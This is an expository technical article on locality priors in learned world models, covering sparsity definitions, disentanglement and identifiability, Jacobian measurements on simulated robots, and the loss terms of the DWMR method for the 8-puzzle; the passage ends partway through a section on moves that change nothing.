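# Locality priors in learned world models: training transitions to change few state variables per action, and whether this disentangles the representation

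## World models, state variables and disentanglement

A world model is a learned model that predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and an action. The environment may be a board game, a simulated room or a robot's workspace. A single action often changes only a small part of it. Pushing a cup across a table, for example, moves the cup but not the lamp or the door. A locality prior is any training term or architecture that builds in this expectation by favouring transitions in which an action changes only a few of the model's internal variables. Researchers hope that these variables will then correspond to the real, separate quantities of the environment, such as the position of each object, whereas ordinary training may produce variables that mix these quantities.

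Bizzaro and Serafini use the term "locality prior" in *Discrete World Models via Regularization* (2026), but the idea is older and has other names. In *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2026), Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues extend a theory of it that they first published in 2022.

### A sliding puzzle seen as images

One of Bizzaro and Serafini's two test environments is the 8-puzzle, a 3×3 board with eight numbered tiles and one blank cell. Four actions move the blank up, down, left or right by swapping it with a neighbouring tile. A move that would push the blank off the board does nothing. The model receives the board only as an 88×88 image in which handwritten digits stand for the tiles. The handwriting changes at every step, so two images of the same board can look quite different.

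A neural network called the encoder turns each image x into a latent state z = enc(x), a vector of internal variables. Here the vector has 64 numbers between 0 and 1, which the program rounds to bits. A predictor takes z and the action a and outputs pred(z, a), an estimate of the next latent state. Training pulls this estimate towards enc(x′), the encoding of the image x′ that actually followed. Many world models also have a decoder, which turns a latent state back into an image. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) gives a more general form in which the encoder reads the whole history of observations and actions, since one image may not show the whole state, although in the puzzle it does.

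A model trained only to minimize prediction error can do so by giving every image the same code. The next code is then perfectly predictable, but the model is useless. This is called collapse, and every method needs a way to prevent it, such as a decoder or a penalty on bits that never vary.

A factored state describes the world with several variables, called factors. The 8-puzzle has two natural sets of factors, either the contents of each of the nine cells or the positions of the eight tiles and the blank. With either set, a legal move changes exactly two of the nine variables. If the state were instead a single variable with one value for each of the 181,440 reachable boards, every legal move would change the entire state and locality would be meaningless.

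### What an action leaves alone

Early planning researchers encountered the same fact when they described actions in logic. If a programmer writes one rule for how painting changes an object and another for how moving changes it, a program cannot conclude that an object painted blue and then moved to the garden is still blue, because the rules don't rule out that moving changes colour. The programmer has to add a "frame axiom" for each property that an action leaves unchanged, which takes almost M×N axioms for M actions and N properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains that the frame problem, in its original, technical sense, is the difficulty of avoiding that list.

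STRIPS, a planning program for robots, uses a convention to avoid listing everything an action leaves unchanged. Each action has a delete list of statements that may no longer hold and an add list of statements that become true. All other statements carry over. To move the robot from a to b, the program deletes "the robot is at a", adds "the robot is at b", and leaves the statements about the boxes unchanged. The technical note *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) already uses the phrase "world models" for sets of such logical statements.

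Two examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show where the convention that most things stay the same after an action needs care. When a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard, the cup's location changes, but if a spoon is resting in the cup, the spoon's location changes too. An action's effects therefore depend on the state in which it occurs. The other example comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who defines every particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on. Under this definition, turning the fridge off changes a property of every particle in the universe, so the convention holds only for a sensible choice of properties.

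The designers of STRIPS made that choice by hand. A learned world model has to learn its own variables, and a locality prior in effect reverses Fodor's point by using "few things change" as a criterion for choosing them. The main question about such priors is whether this criterion is strong enough to pick out the right variables.

### Four kinds of sparsity

Several properties are called sparsity in this literature, and two of them are easy to confuse. Effect sparsity means that each action changes few variables. Dependency sparsity means that each variable's next value depends on few current variables and actions. The table shows that an environment can have either without the other. Each row is a separate environment with four lamps and a single button.

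| What the button does | Lamps that change per press | Current lamps on which a new value depends |
|---|---|---|
| Switches lamp 1 | 1 | 1 (the lamp itself) |
| Switches all four lamps | 4 | 1 (the lamp itself) |
| Lights lamp 1 if an odd number of the four lamps is lit, otherwise turns it off | 0 or 1 | 4 for lamp 1, 1 for the others |
| Lights each lamp if an odd number of the other three is lit, otherwise turns it off | 0 or 4 | 3 |

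The 8-puzzle illustrates the same point with two descriptions of its state. If the variables are the contents of the cells, the next content of the centre cell depends on five of the nine variables, its own content and that of its four neighbours, because the blank may arrive from or leave towards any side. If the variables are the positions of the tiles and the blank, a tile's next position depends only on its own position and the blank's. A move changes two variables in either description, so only dependency sparsity distinguishes between them.

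Lachapelle and colleagues keep the properties apart by drawing two graphs, one from actions to latent variables and one from past latent variables to new ones. In their example a remote control steers a robot in a scene with a tree and a ball. The action reaches only the robot. The robot's next position also depends on the tree, with which it may collide, and the ball's next position depends on the ball, the robot and the tree. An arrow in the action graph marks influence, which is slightly different from change: a ball that is already rolling changes position at a step in which the action had nothing to do with it. (The "sparse temporal dependencies" in the paper's subtitle are dependency sparsity in the sense used here.)

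State-dependent sparsity means that which variables affect which others depends on the current state. The spoon in the cup and the puzzle are both examples. In the puzzle, the action "up" changes two cells, but which two depends on where the blank is, and across all boards it can change any of the nine. A fixed chart of which actions affect which cells would therefore mark every action as affecting every cell, even though every move is local.

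Temporal sparsity means that a variable, or the pattern of dependencies itself, stays the same for many steps at a time. A robot that only turns one joint, and does so at every step, has effect sparsity, but the angle of that joint lacks temporal sparsity because it changes every time. If someone presses a building's master switch once a day, each lamp keeps its value for thousands of steps, so the lamps have temporal sparsity, but the press lacks effect sparsity because it changes every lamp at once.

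### Disentanglement, and why a perfect fit does not secure it

A representation is disentangled when its latent variables match the factors one to one. The variables can be in any order and at any scale, and most definitions also allow any other invertible change to a single variable, such as storing the cube of a position. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) note in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no formal definition is generally accepted, but the shared intuition is that a change in one factor should change one latent variable. Whether a representation is disentangled also depends on which factors are chosen, so a code that matches the cells of the puzzle one to one is not disentangled if the factors are the positions of the tiles.

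Accurate predictions do not guarantee a disentangled representation. If a model with latent variables z predicts every image perfectly, a second model can make the same predictions from h(z), where h is any invertible function that mixes the latent variables. The second model's encoder outputs h(z), its predictor undoes h, applies the original transition and reapplies h, and its decoder undoes h before drawing the image. Each of its latent variables may depend on all the factors. The same ambiguity exists in models without a decoder, because the predictor can still undo and reapply h.

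One remedy is to require the latent variables to be statistically independent, which works for linear mixtures of independent, non-Gaussian factors. Independent component analysis, a standard method for separating mixed signals, is based on this. The remedy fails for general nonlinear mixtures. *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvarinen and Pajunen, 1999) proved that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted.

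In *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) use a construction from Darmois (1952) to explain why independence alone does not single out one set of variables. Take people's heights and weights, which are correlated, and replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. At every height the percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so percentile is independent of height, and the two together still determine weight. The construction could also have started with almost any smooth mixture of height and weight, which would have produced a different independent pair.

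Locatello and colleagues proved a version for disentanglement. For two or more independent latent variables with a probability density, infinitely many invertible maps make every new variable depend on every old one while leaving the joint distribution unchanged. The simplest case is a round Gaussian, which stays the same under any rotation. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) states that the result holds even with infinitely many samples. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods and seven data sets. Random seeds and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to identify the good models without access to the true factors.

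These theorems assume single observations without any order in time, but a world model can also learn from the order of its observations. The missing property is called identifiability. A class of models is identifiable if every model in it that fits the data perfectly recovers the same latent variables, up to stated ambiguities such as order and scale. Hyvärinen and colleagues review results in which time series restore identifiability. If the factors evolve independently of one another, each must be independent of the others at every time lag. This adds many constraints, which are enough for identifiability under further technical conditions.

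In most environments, however, the factors interact, and then sequences with known actions can still leave the choice open. Lachapelle and colleagues give a general example, of which this is a two-variable case. Let the true factors follow

- next z₁ = 0.8 z₁ + 0.1 z₂ + a
- next z₂ = 0.1 z₁ + 0.8 z₂

with equal, independent Gaussian noise on each. Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees, to u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and w = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. The same system becomes

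- next u = 0.9 u + 0.71 a
- next w = 0.7 w + 0.71 a

and the noise keeps its form. A model in u and w fits every sequence exactly as well as one in z₁ and z₂. In the true variables the action reaches one variable, but the variables influence each other. In the rotated ones the variables leave each other alone, but the action reaches both. A preference for sparse effects selects the true pair and a preference for sparse dependencies between variables selects the rotated pair. Simply adding up all the links would also select the rotated pair, by four to five. So it matters a good deal which kind of sparsity a method rewards.

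### Why people want it, and how they measure it

One motive for disentanglement is interpretation. If one latent variable is the position of the ball, a person can read its value, or change it and see what the model predicts. Another motive is transfer. If the weight of the ball changes, a model with separate variables may need to relearn only the part that concerns the ball. Lachapelle and colleagues cite experiments in single-cell biology and on synthetic video in which models with sparse mechanisms adapted faster to unseen interventions. For planning, Kim argues that a factored state may be easier to search and to intervene on than a dense vector, but warns that accurate prediction does not by itself make a latent state useful for control. However, in the large study by Locatello and colleagues, better disentanglement did not seem to reduce the number of examples needed to learn later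 tasks, although those were image models without actions.

Measuring disentanglement requires knowing the environment's true factors. A linear probe is a linear readout trained, with the encoder frozen, to recover these factors from the latent state. For the 8-puzzle, Bizzaro and Serafini train one linear layer to predict the content of each of the nine cells from the 64 latent bits. Because a probe can combine any number of latent variables, it tests whether the information is present in an accessible form, but not whether each factor has its own variable.

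The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) does test for that. It pairs each factor with a different latent variable, takes the absolute correlation within each pair, averages these, and reports the average for the best possible pairing:

MCC = max over pairings π of (1/n) Σᵢ |corr(sᵢ, z_π(i))|

Here s₁ to sₙ are the factors. A score of 1 means that every factor has its own latent variable, up to scale and sign.

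Let s₁ and s₂ be independent factors with equal variance, and let a model store c₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and c₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2. A linear probe recovers both factors without error, since s₁ = (c₁ + c₂)/√2 and s₂ = (c₁ − c₂)/√2. But each latent variable has an absolute correlation of 0.71 with each factor, so the MCC is 0.71 under either pairing. This is the lowest score that any rotation of two such factors can produce. The minimum is lower with more variables. An even mixture of four factors can score 0.5, and an even mixture of sixteen can score 0.25.

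A disentangled code can also have a low MCC, because correlation measures only linear relationships. If each latent variable is the cube of one Gaussian factor, the code is disentangled by the usual definition, but its MCC is only 0.77. A linear regression that predicts the factors from the latent variables also reaches a correlation of only 0.77. It therefore helps to report MCC alongside the regression's correlation, as Lachapelle and colleagues do. The regression's correlation is never lower than MCC, and a much higher value suggests that the latent variables mix factors.

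A linear probe is somewhat stricter when the code consists of bits. If a code replaces s₂ with a bit that is 1 whenever s₁ and s₂ differ, no linear readout can recover s₂. But if the code has spare bits, a linear probe can succeed even when the factors are entangled. Suppose one bit means "both factors are on", a second means "only s₁ is on" and a third means "only s₂ is on". Adding the first two gives s₁ exactly, although every bit depends on both factors. The puzzle encoder has 64 bits, though 18 would be enough to number every board, and Bizzaro and Serafini assess its representations only with probes. A high probe score shows that the board can be read linearly from the code, but not whether any bit depends on only one cell.

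## Whether actions really change few variables

Bizzaro and Serafini write that in most domains, a single action modifies only a small subset of the state variables and leaves the rest unchanged. Their two examples are the position of one tile in a puzzle and the angle of one joint in a robot. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a physical reason to expect this. The world consists of largely independent things that can influence one another only at close range, which seldom happens. An agent's reach is also limited, so most of its surroundings behave as they would have without it.

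Both papers assume that actions change few state variables, but neither measures how often this is true. When it is true, a locality prior pushes a model towards the real structure of its environment, but when an action changes many variables, the prior penalizes the model for predicting those changes correctly.

### The count depends on the variables

A move in the 8-puzzle changes only two of nine variables. A Rubik's cube is a harder case because a quarter turn of one face moves 20 of the 54 stickers. Eight are on the turned face, whose centre sticker only spins, and three are on each of the four neighbouring faces.

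Other descriptions of the cube give other counts, none of them close to the puzzle's two. If the variables are the colours at the 54 places, a quarter turn of a solved cube changes only 12 of them, because the stickers on the turning face all have the same colour. If the variables are the places of the 20 movable pieces, the turn changes 8. Splitting each piece's state into a position and an orientation gives 40 variables. Under a common convention for measuring orientation, a quarter turn of the top face changes 8 of these, a turn of the right face 12 and a turn of the front face 16, although the three turns are physically alike.

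The robot joint shows the same dependence. Take an arm that moves in a plane, with two links of length 1. Let θ₁ be the angle of the shoulder and θ₂ the bend of the elbow. The positions of the elbow and the hand are

- elbow = (cos θ₁, sin θ₁)
- hand = (cos θ₁ + cos(θ₁ + θ₂), sin θ₁ + sin(θ₁ + θ₂))

Turning the shoulder of a two-joint arm changes one of its two joint angles. But if the arm is straight and points along the first axis, a quarter turn takes the elbow from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and the hand from (2, 0) to (0, 2), so all four coordinates change. On an arm with seven joints, the same turn would still change one angle but move every link beyond the shoulder. Conversely, pulling the hand straight back towards the shoulder changes one coordinate of the hand but both angles. An image shows where the links are, so a model that learns from images starts closer to the coordinates than to the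 angles.

*Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) uses a standard benchmark in which a robot gripper pushes a block. The state variables include the block's position relative to the gripper, which changes whenever the gripper moves, even if the block stays still. They deleted these relative-position variables before applying their method.

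### Rare contacts fill a fixed chart

A fixed graph of influences for the 8-puzzle would link every action to every cell. Pitis and colleagues argue that in most environments such a graph has an arrow between almost every pair of variables. The graph needs an arrow wherever one variable can ever influence another, however unlikely that is. Any ball may hit any other during a game of billiards, so the graph connects them all, although few balls collide at any given moment. The graph for a two-armed robot needs arrows from each arm to the other because the arms can touch.

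They therefore restrict the chart to a region of states. While the two arms are far apart, the chart has no arrows between them, and the robot splits into two independent parts. Seitzer and colleagues describe the same state-dependent sparsity for a robot arm in front of an object on a table. The fixed chart connects everything, but the arm can move the object only when it makes contact.

Seitzer and colleagues count an agent as influencing an object in a given state if the probabilities of the object's next state depend on which action the agent takes. An arm that hovers beside a cup and then moves away counts as influencing the cup, because another action would have knocked it. Influence therefore depends on the state, not on which action the agent chooses. They tested how well several methods could tell states with influence from states without it in a simulated task of picking up and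 placing an object, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Their own estimate scored 0.97, and a rule based on contacts scored 0.79. The contact rule probably scored lower because an arm just short of the object can still reach it within the step.

Pitis and colleagues also provide indirect evidence that parts of an environment are often independent. Their method takes two recorded transitions in which, say, the ball and the paddle in a simulated game of Pong do not interact, and splices the ball from one with the paddle from the other. If the parts did interact, the spliced transitions would be physically wrong and would presumably mislead an agent that learned from them. In Pong, adding one spliced transition for each real one raised the agent's success rate from 13% to 44% with 25,000 real transitions, and from 78% to 85% with 250,000. In two tasks with blocks and pucks, a handwritten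 rule that the gripper does not affect objects more than 10 centimetres away was enough to roughly double the speed of learning. In all these tasks, however, the researchers supplied the separate objects as variables, and they did not report how often the objects interacted.

### The derivatives of eight simulated robots

Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Sparsity*, tested the premise on robot benchmarks that many researchers use. They point out that earlier work on sparse world models had mostly relied on specially built environments whose dependencies were known in advance. Their eight tasks come from MuJoCo Playground, a collection of simulated robots. Its simulator computes the next state s′ = step(s, a) from the state s and the action a, and it can also compute the exact derivatives of this function. These form two matrices, called Jacobians:

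- state Jacobian: ∂s′ⱼ/∂sᵢ, the effect of a small change in current variable i on next variable j
- action Jacobian: ∂s′ⱼ/∂aₖ, the effect of a small change in action component k on next variable j

If an entry is zero in every state, the next variable does not depend on that input. If it is zero in one state, a small change to the input has no first-order effect there, though a larger change might still affect the next variable.

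For each task, the researchers trained an agent by reinforcement learning and recorded a million steps of its behaviour. They treated a derivative as zero if its absolute value was below 10⁻¹², to allow for rounding error. Then they counted the entries that were zero at every recorded step. These counts are upper limits, since an entry that was always zero may be nonzero in a state the agent never visited.

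| Task | State variables | State entries always zero | Action entries always zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| BallInCup (catch a ball on a string) | 8 | 0 of 64 | 0 of 16 |
| CartpoleBalance (balance a pole on a cart) | 4 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 4 |
| CheetahRun (run on two legs) | 18 | 17 of 324 (5.25%) | 0 of 108 |
| ReacherHard (reach a target with a two-joint arm) | 4 | 3 of 16 (18.75%) | 0 of 8 |
| FingerSpin (keep a hinged object spinning) | 6 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
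| FingerTurnEasy (turn the object to a target) | 6 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
| WalkerRun (run upright on two legs) | 18 | 17 of 324 (5.25%) | 0 of 108 |
| SwimmerSwimmer6 (swim with a chain of six links) | 16 | 30 of 256 (11.72%) | 0 of 80 |

In every task, each component of the action influenced every state variable at some point. In four tasks, each current state variable also influenced every next-state variable at some point. In the other tasks, at most 18.75% of these state-to-state influences were always zero.

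The few zeros that remain probably arise because physics is the same everywhere on the floor, and have little to do with locality. A runner's horizontal position affects its own next value, but on flat ground it doesn't affect the other 17 variables, which gives 17 zeros. The swimmer has two such coordinates among its 16 variables, and each has no effect on the other 15, which gives 30 zeros. For the two-joint arm, the angle of the first joint plays the same role and accounts for three zeros. The cart does not fit this explanation, since its position along the rail should not matter much either, yet none of its entries was always zero.

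Some entries are zero in most steps but not in all. In FingerTurnEasy, a finger with two joints pushes an object that turns on a hinge. Pandaram and colleagues found that 17 of the 36 entries in the state Jacobian were zero in 85% of steps. If the variables are in the simulator's usual order, 16 of these entries are the ones that link the finger with the object, so the two did not affect each other most of the time. The table above counts none of the 17 as zero because of the other 15% of steps. In a sequence of frames from a finger task, half of the entries in the two Jacobians combined were zero while the object turned freely, and none were zero while the finger pushed it.

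Other tasks show similar switches. In BallInCup, many entries are zero when the string is loose, and few are when it is taut or the ball lies in the cup. In CheetahRun, the share of zeros varies with the gait, presumably because it depends on which feet touch the ground. Within a task, the share tends to take only a few distinct values, and most entries stay zero or nonzero for several steps before switching, so the dependencies are also temporally sparse. The exception is ReacherHard, where the arm touches nothing and no entry ever switches.

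### Plain networks do not find the zeros

Pandaram and colleagues then asked whether an ordinary neural network would learn this structure by itself. They trained networks with two layers of 512 units to predict the next state, and counted a derivative as zero if it was below 10⁻⁶. Training increased the share of zeros, but the share stayed several orders of magnitude below the simulator's.

Next they trained networks using the true Jacobians, which would not be available outside a simulator. Some networks had to match the true Jacobians as well as the next state. Others were penalized only on entries that are zero in the true Jacobian. Both methods raised the share of zeros significantly but left it far too low. Penalizing the size of all derivatives, which doesn't require knowing the true ones, also produced more zeros but made the predictions worse.

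This is good evidence that sparse dependencies do not emerge on their own, and Pandaram and colleagues conclude that world models need architectures that can switch dependencies on and off with the state. It is weaker evidence that plain networks get the physics wrong, because they are built from smooth functions, whose derivatives are seldom almost exactly zero, and the test penalizes a false influence of one in ten thousand as much as a large one. Knowing the true Jacobians also barely changed the accuracy of one-step predictions. The researchers expect the extra dependencies to harm generalization and predictions over many steps, but they did not test either.

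### What the measurements refute

These results rule out a single sparse dependency graph that is valid in every state for these robots. A method that learns one fixed set of arrows and removes as many as it can will either find almost nothing to remove or remove arrows that matter during contact. More varied recordings would not change this, because an entry that is nonzero even once cannot count as always zero.

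Many of the nonzero entries for actions may be negligible, since anything above 10⁻¹² counts as nonzero. Pandaram and colleagues report how often entries are zero but not how large the others are, so these environments might still be sparse under a penalty that ignores tiny influences. But some of the influences are certainly large, because a torque on one joint of a robot accelerates the others.

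The two-link arm shows how. Its accelerations follow from the torques through a matrix M, which describes how the masses resist being turned: accelerations = M⁻¹ × torques, if the arm is at rest and gravity is left out. With a mass of 1 kilogram at the elbow and another at the hand, links of 1 metre, and the elbow bent at a right angle,

- M = [3 1; 1 1]
- M⁻¹ = [0.5 −0.5; −0.5 1.5]

A torque of 1 newton-metre at the shoulder therefore accelerates the shoulder by 0.5 radians per second squared and the elbow by −0.5. The forearm lags behind as the upper arm starts to swing, and this unintended effect on the elbow is as large as the intended effect on the shoulder. After a hundredth of a second, both joint speeds have changed by 0.005 radians per second and both angles by a few hundred-thousandths of a radian. These changes are small but far above the threshold.

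Bizzaro and Serafini's single-joint example still holds for a different kind of action. If the command is "bend the elbow to 90 degrees" and a controller holds the other joints in place until the movement is complete, only the elbow angle differs afterwards. Most of the robots in the benchmark receive torques instead. Whether an action changes few variables therefore depends on how both actions and variables are defined.

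The choice of agent also affects only some of the results. A trained agent seeks out the contacts its task requires, whereas Seitzer and colleagues note that an untrained robot rarely controls the object. The 85% in the finger task would probably be higher for random movements and lower for an agent that pushed the object constantly. The researchers list using trained agents as a limitation, along with the small number of tasks.

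These environments are also limited to one robot and at most one other object. The premise is more plausible in a crowded scene. If the finger, with its four variables of position and speed, were among ten hinged objects with two variables each, a torque would influence 4 of the 24 variables while the finger touched nothing and 6 while it touched one object. The finger's own variables would still change together, so in such a scene it is more accurate to expect an action to affect few objects than few variables. A prior that counts individual variables would penalize every movement of a body with many joints.

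### How long a step lasts

All these counts depend on the time between successive states. Over several steps, the Jacobian is the product of the single-step Jacobians, so indirect influences become direct ones. If each variable in a long row depends on itself and its two neighbours, after two steps it depends on five variables, and after k steps on 2k + 1. In billiards, only one ball may be moving one frame after the cue strikes, but the shot may have moved ten by the time the balls stop.

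Very short steps cause the opposite problem. Every variable changes less as the step shrinks, so if we ignore changes below some fixed size, eventually no variable counts as changed. This is true of any smooth set of variables, including one that mixes all the factors, so seeing few changes over a very short step is weak evidence that the variables are the right ones. A useful step is long enough for an action to have a clear effect but short enough that the effect has not spread to other variables.

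Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, measured changes over short intervals in real video. They used outlines of objects in YouTube clips and of pedestrians in street scenes, more than 300,000 pairs of frames in all, and recorded how much the horizontal position, the vertical position and the area of each outline changed. To each set of changes Δ they fitted a curve proportional to

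exp(−λ|Δ|^α)

With α = 2 this is a Gaussian. Smaller values of α give a sharper peak at zero and longer tails, which means many small changes and a few large ones. The fitted values were between 0.44 and 0.69. With α = 0.5, about 28% of changes are smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, compared with 8% for a Gaussian. About 2.2% are larger than three standard deviations, compared with 0.3% for a Gaussian.

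These are strong departures from a Gaussian, and they remained when the researchers compared frames further apart. Longer gaps also seemed to make learning easier. The researchers trained an image model on pairs of street frames, with a term that favours changes with this peaked distribution. When the average gap between frames rose from 0.05 to 0.15 seconds, the model's MCC with the measured positions and areas rose from 0.66 to 0.80. It levelled off at still longer gaps.

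The video measurements support temporal sparsity but do not establish effect sparsity. Each variable tends to change little and occasionally jump, but even with α = 0.5, nearly three quarters of the changes exceed a tenth of a standard deviation, so "sparse" does not mean that most variables stay still. The variables also do not change one at a time. Klindt and colleagues found that changes in position and size depend on each other, as expected when a person walks towards the camera. Their proof that peaked changes suffice to recover the true factors, up to order and sign, assumes that the factors change independently. However, removing this dependence by shuffling the recorded changes did not clearly improve disentanglement.

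The videos also contain no record of actions. In some of the street scenes, the clearest action is the steering of the car that carries the camera. When that car turns, every pedestrian in view shifts across the image at once, although none has changed course.

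## A penalty on the number of bits an action flips

Bizzaro and Serafini penalize change by counting flipped bits. Their method, Discrete World Models via Regularization (DWMR), encodes each image as a row of bits, and the user sets a range, such as one to six, for how many should flip in a single step. Because a bit either flips or stays the same, the count needs no threshold for negligible changes like those that complicated the measurements on simulated robots.

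### Bits learned by redrawing the image

Earlier world models that represented states as bits, before DWMR, learned those bits with a decoder. Latplan trains on unlabelled pairs of images from before and after an action, reducing the difference between each image and the decoder's reconstruction of it from the bits. It then produces rules for actions in terms of these bits, so that an ordinary planning program can find a sequence of actions from a start image to a goal image.

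Bits learned in this way can be unstable. *Towards Stable Symbol Grounding with Zero-Suppressed State AutoEncoder* (2019) encoded each of 100 images from several puzzles 100 times, with and without added noise, and measured how much the bits varied. It also tested an encoder that keeps many bits constant across all states, which gives a more compact code.

DeepCubeAI, which Agostinelli and Soltani (2024) present in *Learning Discrete World Models for Heuristic Search*, also uses a decoder. Representing states as bits helps planning because rounding after every step removes any error smaller than 0.5, and because the program can recognize a state it has already visited by comparing two rows of bits. Agostinelli and Soltani first trained the encoder and decoder, then the predictor, but the predictor never became perfect. They therefore trained all three together, with a loss that pulls the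 prediction and the encoding towards each other. *Learning Neural-Symbolic Descriptive Planning Models via Cube-Space Priors* (2020) similarly reports that a version of Latplan that learned states and actions separately tended to do significantly worse than one that learned them jointly, when both could use 100 action labels.

DeepCubeAI has no term that limits the number of bits an action flips. It still ran its learned model for thousands of steps without accumulating errors, and it solved more than 99% of the test problems in four puzzles, including the Rubik's cube, whose turns are far less local than moves in the 8-puzzle. A locality penalty is therefore not necessary for learning an accurate world model that represents states as bits.

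Bizzaro and Serafini object to decoders because reconstructing pixels can favour visual detail over the information needed to predict an action's effects. In their 8-puzzle, for example, a code has to record the shape of each handwritten digit to reconstruct the board accurately, even though the handwriting changes at random at every step.

### Two updates per batch

DWMR needs no decoder, only the encoder and the predictor. Let p₁ to p_K be the encoder's K outputs, b the bits after rounding at 0.5, and p̂′ the predicted probabilities of the next bits. The predictor's targets b′ come from a second copy of the encoder, applied to the next image. After every update, the weights φ′ of this copy move a little towards the weights φ of the main encoder:

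φ′ ← τφ′ + (1 − τ)φ

With τ near 0.9, the copy is roughly an average over the last ten updates. BYOL, an image-learning method that relies on such a copy to avoid collapse, uses τ above 0.996, or an average over roughly 250 updates or more. In DWMR, the penalties prevent collapse, and the copy mainly keeps training steady. Training treats b′ as fixed, so no gradient flows back through the next image.

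Once trained, the predictor works with bits, but gradients require numbers that vary smoothly. Each batch of 256 transitions therefore produces two updates. The first leaves the encoder alone and trains the predictor to turn b into b′. The second trains the encoder and the predictor together on the full loss, with the probabilities p in place of the bits. (In the part of the paper on ablations, the second update uses a straight-through estimator, which feeds rounded bits forward but computes gradients as if no rounding had taken place.)

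Two-step training improved modestly on simpler schemes. On noisy images of the 8-puzzle, a linear probe on the predicted bits classified 83% of the cells correctly after two-step training, 81% with a straight-through estimator alone, and 74% when the predictor had trained only on probabilities.

### Making the bits informative

The loss is a weighted sum of five terms:

loss = prediction + λ_var · variance + λ_cor · correlation + λ_cos · coskewness + λ_loc · locality

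The prediction term is the cross-entropy between p̂′ and b′. For each bit, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the correct value, which is 0.01 if that probability was 99% and 4.6 if it was 1%.

The variance term prevents bits from staying constant:

variance term = (1/K) Σₖ max(0, γ − SDₖ)

SDₖ is the standard deviation of pₖ over the batch, and γ is slightly below 0.5, the largest standard deviation possible for values between 0 and 1. To reach γ, pₖ must be close to 0 for about half of the images and close to 1 for the rest. The term therefore also pushes the encoder towards confident outputs, which matters for the count of flips.

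Sixty-four copies of a single bit would satisfy the variance term. The correlation term rules this out by penalizing the average absolute correlation across the 2,016 pairs of bits when K is 64. The coskewness term applies a similar penalty to the 41,664 triples. For each triple, the program rescales each bit to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, multiplies the three values for each image, averages the products over the batch, and penalizes the absolute value of that average.

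Triples matter because a bit can be redundant without correlating with any other bit. Let A and B be independent bits, each on half of the time, and let C be on whenever A and B differ. C correlates with neither A nor B, although the two together determine it. If "off" is rescaled to −1 and "on" to +1, the product of A, B and C is −1 in all four possible cases, so their coskewness is −1, the most extreme value for such bits. Redundancy among four bits can still go unpenalized, and codes can satisfy the whole loss without being disentangled.

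Full independence is impossible in any case, because the code has far more bits than the boards require.

The variance term also affects which readable codes are available. The simplest has a bit for each statement such as "tile 3 is in cell 5". Eight tiles and eight cells give exactly 64 bits, and a tile in none of those cells must be in the ninth. A legal move flips at most two bits. But each bit is on for only one board in nine, so its standard deviation is 0.31 and the variance term penalizes it. A bit for "tile 3 is in one of cells 1 to 4" also depends on only one tile, but it is on for four boards in nine and has a standard deviation of 0.50. The loss therefore allows disentangled codes, though it discourages the simplest one.

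### Counting the flips

The locality term first measures how far the code moves in one transition:

d = (1/0.75K) Σₖ |pₖ − b′ₖ|, counting only bits with |pₖ − b′ₖ| > 0.5

This is a soft Hamming distance. The ordinary Hamming distance is the number of positions in which two rows of bits differ, and here each flip counts by its size, between 0.5 and 1. Bizzaro and Serafini divide by 0.75K instead of K because 0.75 is the midpoint of that range, which is meant to make d a better estimate of the fraction of flipped bits. The penalty for one transition is then

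max(0, |d − m| − w)², with m = (L + U)/2K and w = (U − L)/2K

where L and U are the lowest and highest acceptable numbers of flips. The program averages this over the batch. The penalty is zero inside the window from L/K to U/K and grows with the square of the distance outside it.

In the paper's example, L is 1 and U is 6. With 64 bits, m is 0.0547, w is 0.0391, and the window runs from 0.0156 to 0.0938. A fully confident flip, in which p is 0 and b′ is 1 or the reverse, adds 1/48 to d.

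| Confident flips | d | Distance outside the window | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0156 | 0.00024 |
| 2 | 0.0417 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.0833 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.1042 | 0.0104 | 0.00011 |
| 6 | 0.1250 | 0.0313 | 0.00098 |
| 8 | 0.1667 | 0.0729 | 0.0053 |

Dividing by 0.75K lowers the upper limit from its nominal six flips to 0.75 × 6 = 4.5, so an action can make only four confident flips without a penalty. Flips are normally confident because the variance term pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1. To allow six confident flips, a user would have to set U to 8.

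Eight flips of size 0.55 add up to 4.4 and incur no penalty, so an encoder could in principle avoid the penalty by making its bits less certain instead of flipping fewer of them, although the variance term counteracts this.

The difference between four and six would matter in some puzzles. In LightsOut, one of Latplan's test domains, pressing a light on a 4×4 grid switches that light and its direct neighbours. With one bit per light, a press in the middle of the grid flips five bits. The example window would penalize this code, even though it matches the lights one to one.

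The locality term compares the encodings of two images that the environment produced, and its gradient reaches only the encoder. When too many bits flip, the gradient pulls the current code towards the next one. The predictor learns indirectly to make few changes, because its targets differ little from the current codes.

### Moves that change nothing

The lower limit is harder to justify than the upper one. Some actions don't change the board, so a correct code would flip no bits for them. Yet with L = 1, the penalty is higher for zero flips than for five.

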